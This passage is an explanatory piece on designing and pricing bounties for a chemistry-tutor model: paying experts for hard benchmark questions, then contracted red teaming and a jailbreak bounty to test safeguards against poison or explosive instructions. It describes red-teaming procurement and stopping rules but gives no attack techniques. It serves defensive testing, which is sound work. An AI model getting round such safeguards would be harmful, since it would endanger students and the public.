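An invented case shows how a buyer can compare and combine these schemes. A company is about to release a chemistry tutor for students, built on a language model. It needs 300 valid, distinct chemistry questions that current models fail. It also needs to test the safeguards that should stop the tutor from helping anyone make poisons or explosives. All prices, rates and quantities are assumed unless a source is cited.

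### The cost of a valid question

Let p be the pay for each accepted question, a the share of submissions the company accepts, and r the cost of reviewing one submission. Of the accepted questions, a share v is valid and a share u does not repeat another question. Then

cost per valid, distinct question = (p·a + r) / (a·v·u)

The numerator is the average amount the company spends per submission, since it reviews every question but pays only for those it accepts. The denominator is the average number of valid, distinct questions per submission.

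The company could pay for any question that a set of models gets wrong, after a brief review. Or it could have experts solve each question blind, and pay more for those the experts get right and the models get wrong.

| Assumed input | Pay for stumping models | Pay when experts solve and models fail |
|---|---|---|
| Pay per accepted question (p) | $200 | $400 |
| Share accepted (a) | 20% | 50% |
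| Review cost per submission (r) | $15 | $150 |
| Valid share (v) | 75% | 95% |
| Share that are not repeats (u) | 80% | 80% |
| **Cost per valid, distinct question** | **$458** | **$921** |

The first offer is half the price, but to get 300 valid questions, the company would end up with 400 distinct ones and not know which 100 were faulty. If it also audits each accepted question, at an assumed $300 each, the first offer's cost rises to (40 + 15 + 60) / 0.12, or $958, and the second offer becomes slightly cheaper.

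About 16 of the second offer's 316 distinct questions would also be faulty, so the comparison is fair if the audit catches about 84% of the faults in the first set, which would leave 16 there too.

The assumed valid share of 75% is in line with published checks, including the 18% expert disagreement that Phan and colleagues found in biology, chemistry and health. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam and found 16 whose reference answers were incorrect or physically impossible. With a sample this small, the true share of faulty answers could be from about 10% to 25%. Those questions had been through more review than the first offer includes, so 75% may be too high.

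The ranking depends on the price of the audit and the valid share. The next table gives the cost of the first offer under different assumptions. The second offer costs $921 in every case.

| Assumed audit cost per accepted question | 65% valid | 75% valid | 85% valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | $913 | $792 | $699 |
| $300 | $1,106 | $958 | $846 |
| $400 | $1,298 | $1,125 | $993 |

If 75% of the accepted questions are valid, the first offer is cheaper when an audit costs less than about $278. If an audit costs $300, the first offer is cheaper when more than 78% of the accepted questions are valid. A buyer who can check validity cheaply and reliably, for example by having a computer verify proofs, can therefore pay for difficulty alone and sort the valid questions from the invalid ones afterwards, but this is seldom possible for chemistry questions.

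The company could also refuse to pay for questions that fail the audit, which would cut the cost of the first offer from $958 to $875. But writers would earn only $30 per submission on average, or about 21 minutes' pay at $86 an hour. If they insisted on about $267 per question instead of $200, the saving would disappear. Under the second offer, a submission earns $200 on average, or more than two hours' pay. The valid share probably depends partly on this difference in pay, although they are separate in the formula.

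Checking for repeats first saves money. If the company can spot them at no cost before it pays for a question or reviews it closely, the first offer costs $792 with the audit and the second costs $737. These figures assume that repeats are equally common among accepted and rejected submissions.

### Draft terms for the questions

The company chooses the second offer and asks for short proposals first, which lets it catch repeats before anyone writes a full question. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, ran a two-stage bounty for agent evaluations in 2024. Applicants submitted a design, and those who went on to build it received £2,000 for computing costs. AISI expected to pay £100 to £200 per hour of development for a successful task and promised to tell people as early as possible how likely they were to earn the money.

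In its early task bounty, METR paid for bare ideas by lottery. Contributors got a 10% chance of $200 if METR developed their idea into a full specification. This avoids sending many $20 payments, but a cautious expert would probably prefer a small, certain fee.

The chemistry company sorts its questions into a coverage grid with six branches of chemistry and five kinds of reasoning, such as predicting a product or interpreting a spectrum. It wants about ten valid questions in each of the 30 cells. METR wanted agents to get stuck in different ways on different tasks, because a small improvement in one skill could otherwise produce a sudden jump in scores. The grid includes several kinds of reasoning for the same reason.

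With assumed amounts throughout, the company's terms are:

- The company pays $50 for each proposal it approves. The proposal must name the skill the question tests, state any conventions the answer relies on, and explain how the writer will derive the answer.
- The writer earns another $250 when two experts, working separately and without the answer key, reach the writer's answer.
- Only then does the company run the question on a named list of models. If they fail it, the writer earns a further $100.
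- The first three accepted questions in a cell earn an extra $100 each. The company stops approving proposals for a cell once it has 11 distinct questions, which leaves room for an occasional faulty one.
- A question that reuses an accepted idea with different details earns $100 in total.
- The company also buys one question per cell that models can answer, for $300, in case a later model loses that skill.
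- The company holds back a quarter of each payment above the proposal fee for 60 days, while other experts audit a random sample.

The experts need to check the wording as well as the answer. Zhai and colleagues classified the faults in Humanity's Last Exam and found that incorrect answers made up 97.2% of the answer faults in biology and medicine but only 71.4% in chemistry. In chemistry, more than half of the faults in the questions were errors of format or meaning. A missing unit or an ambiguous structure can spoil a question even when the chemistry is correct.

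The extra $100 for an empty cell is meant to encourage experts to write about less familiar topics. *Prosocial and Financial Incentives for Biodiversity Conservation* (2024) describes earlier research on volunteers who record wildlife, in which the diversity of species reported fell after monetary rewards were offered, perhaps because people concentrated on species that earned money. A flat rate for chemistry questions could likewise bring in fifty questions on reaction rates and none on polymers.

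Other projects have paid for coverage directly. *Participatory Patterns in an International Air Quality Monitoring Initiative* (2015) describes a contest in four European cities with prizes for measuring pollution across the widest range of places and times. One €250 prize also required at least an hour and a half of monitoring on each of nine days, so a quick tour of the city was not enough. The incentives' effects were only somewhat visible in the data, so the contest is more useful as a design to borrow than as evidence that the design works.

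If a cell stays empty, the company can raise the rate for that cell alone. Paying an extra $400 for each of 11 polymer questions costs $4,400, while paying it for all 316 distinct questions would cost $126,400. The company shouldn't announce a schedule of increases, because writers with good ideas would wait for the top rate. It also has to assign questions to cells itself, or writers will describe ordinary questions as belonging to whichever cell pays most.

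### Contracted hours first, then a bounty

For the safeguard test, the company draws up another grid with five kinds of harm and six kinds of attack. It hires two teams of red teamers at an assumed $90 an hour. The teams work separately, and each spends six hours on every cell, for a total of 360 hours and $32,400. The overlap between their findings gives a rough estimate of how many weaknesses remain. If no attack on a cell succeeds in 12 hours, people with similar skills are unlikely to succeed there more often than about once every four hours.

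The company then blocks the attacks the teams found and opens a bounty on the updated tutor. It pays an assumed $2,000 for each new jailbreak, up to ten, and $20,000 for a universal one. A jailbreak counts as new if it still works after the earlier fixes. Li and colleagues allow the same definition of an unseen failure in their method for deciding when to stop testing.

The formula can also be used to decide when to move from contracted hours to the bounty. Suppose one bounty report in ten is valid and new, and every report takes two hours to review at $86 an hour. Because the company pays only after confirming that a report is valid and new, v and u are 1, and each narrow jailbreak costs (200 + 172) / 0.1, or $3,720. This is the cost of about 41 contracted hours, so the bounty is cheaper once the teams need more time than that to find something new.

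The teams can estimate that time from their own records. *STADS* (2018) treats software testing as a search for new species and estimates the chance that the next test will find one. If the teams recorded 80 successful attacks in 360 hours, and four kinds of attack appeared only once, the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next success will be a new kind is 4/80, or 5%. A success takes 4.5 hours on average, so finding a new kind would take about 90 hours and cost $8,100. The company should stop paying for general searching at that point, though it may still want to pay for hours in a cell that the bounty hunters ignore.

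The whole plan fits an assumed budget of $440,000. Its quantities are based on the rates assumed for the second offer, at which about 790 submissions produce 300 valid, distinct questions.

| Expense | Assumed quantities and rates | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct accepted questions | 316 × $400 | $126,400 |
| Repeats | 79 × $100 | $7,900 |
| Extra pay in nearly empty cells | 90 × $100 | $9,000 |
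| Approved proposals that led nowhere | 395 × $50 | $19,750 |
| Questions that models can answer | 30 × $250, plus proposal fees counted above | $7,500 |
| Expert review | 790 × $150 | $118,500 |
| Final audit of a random sample | 60 × $300 | $18,000 |
| Contracted red teaming | 360 hours × $90 | $32,400 |
| Bounties, if people claim them all | 10 × $2,000 + $20,000 | $40,000 |
| Review of bounty reports | 100 × 2 hours × $86 | $17,200 |
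| Reserve | | $43,350 |

The reserve is there mainly because the acceptance rate is a guess. If the company accepts 40% of submissions instead of 50%, it needs about 197 more of them, which adds roughly $39,500 in review costs and proposal fees.

### Warning signs to check each week

At about 60 submissions a week, the company will have most of its questions after 13 weeks. That gives it time to correct bad terms if it notices problems early. The thresholds in the table are assumed, and a pilot would help set better ones.

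| Warning sign | Assumed threshold | Change in terms |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats | More than 30% of accepted questions | Close full cells, and recruit from other specialisms |
| Trick questions | Experts call more than 10% ambiguous or artificial | Suspend the difficulty bonus for that type of question, and tighten the proposal form |
| Disputes | Writers win more than a third of their appeals | Rewrite the acceptance rule with examples, and pay a third expert to settle appeals |
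| Review backlog | More than two weeks of work | Approve fewer proposals until reviewers catch up |

Some increase in repeats is normal. *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) proposes that the number of distinct ways a language model fails grows only logarithmically with the number of failures people observe. If going from 100 reports to 200 reveals three new kinds of failure, the next three would take another 200 reports. The paper presents this as an assumption that has yet to be tested directly. If it holds for jailbreaks, paying the same people for more of the same work will quickly become wasteful, and the company should hire different people or change the target.

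Trick questions are harder to count because the writer may not have intended a trick. In the physics review, *The Answer Is Not the Argument* describes three questions set in imaginary universes whose rules were too vague to give a unique answer. Another question, about metal fatigue, relied on an unstated limit of ten million load cycles, although one million is an equally standard choice. A model that chose one million would fail, and the writer would profit from the omission under a simple bonus. The company can prevent this by asking writers to list every convention on the proposal form before it runs any models.

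If disputes lead the company to change its rules, it should still apply the old ones to proposals it has already approved. Google did something similar on 1 October 2026, when it stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities in its open-source software because of automated submissions, the vast majority of which it said were invalid. Markovic (2026) reports in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* that the pause did not affect earlier submissions.

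A backlog can build up quickly. According to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*, submissions to the platform Bugcrowd more than quadrupled over three weeks in March. If that happened to the chemistry company, and its reviewers could handle 65 submissions a week, they would end the three weeks with more than eight weeks of extra work. Good submissions cause the same problem. In *The pressure*, curl's founder describes spending almost all his working time on security reports, which were arriving at more than one a day.

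The proposal stage protects the question reviewers, because nobody can submit a full question without approval. The jailbreak bounty has no such stage, so the company limits newcomers to one open report until they have submitted a valid one. This limit needs an exception for urgent findings. TechSpot's *AI is flooding Apple with fake bug reports* (2026) reports that Apple capped the number of reports a researcher could have open and imposed a 30-day wait on anyone who reached the cap. The security firm Bynario had used ChatGPT to find more than 50 flaws in three weeks, and the cap initially kept it from reporting five of them. One was worth up to $200,000 on the black market. Researchers could ask Apple for a higher limit, but the chemistry company could do better by immediately reviewing any report that includes a working demonstration on the live tutor.

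It could also pay more for reports that take less time to check. According to Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs*, Google has changed its rewards to encourage reports with concrete proof and, ideally, a suggested fix. For a jailbreak, the equivalent would be a saved conversation that reviewers can replay in a few minutes.

### When to stop

The company should stop buying questions when the next valid, distinct one would cost more than it is worth, even if money remains. We assume a ceiling of $1,500 for each such question. The company should estimate the next one's cost from recent figures for u, because early questions rarely repeat others and the average cost so far is therefore too low.

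Under the draft terms, a submission costs $225 + $150·u on average, where u is the share of accepted questions that are distinct. This includes review, proposal fees and the lower rate for repeats. Each submission yields an average of 0.475·u valid, distinct questions, so each such question costs about $908 when u is 80% and $1,500 when u is 40%. The company should estimate u from the last four weeks together, because a single week has too few questions. If 12 of a week's 30 accepted questions are distinct, the underlying share could be anywhere from about 25% to 58%.

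The company should also check which cells are still empty before it stops. If repeats are common because writers keep choosing reaction rates, it should close those cells and spend the remaining money on polymers. If questions for the empty cells also cost more than $1,500 each, even after the company raises the rate and invites writers directly, it should publish the set with the gap clearly marked.

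The safeguard test needs a different rule, because one missed weakness can matter more than fifty minor ones. The company keeps the bounty open for a fixed period, even if nobody finds anything in the first weeks, and completes the contracted hours in every high-harm cell. It can then use a trial with ordinary students to decide whether it has seen enough everyday failures.

Checking the trial results every week raises the chance of a false reassurance. Suppose the risk of unseen failures is still too high, and each weekly check has a 5% chance of wrongly indicating that it is acceptable. If the checks were independent, the chance of at least one false reassurance in 12 weeks would be 46%. Weekly totals overlap, so the real figure would be lower, but still above 5%. Li and colleagues' bound avoids this problem.

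Their method works like a series of bets that the risk of a new kind of failure has fallen below a chosen level. The stake grows after each session without a new failure and shrinks after each new failure. A large enough stake is strong evidence that the risk is below that level. The method splits the stake among bets with many different starting dates, so a first month with many new failures does not ruin them all.

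The company can also test some kinds of session more heavily than students use them, as long as it corrects for the difference. If questions about laboratory work make up 5% of real use but 20% of the trial, each new failure on those questions should count as a quarter of a failure. The company must know both percentages and include every kind of session at least occasionally.

Li and colleagues warn that the bound doesn't reflect how much harm a failure does. Even a one-in-a-million chance per session could be too high if the failure is giving out a recipe for a toxic gas, and the company can't afford enough ordinary sessions to rule out a failure that rare. It therefore keeps any unclaimed bounty money available after release, when more people will be trying to break the tutor.
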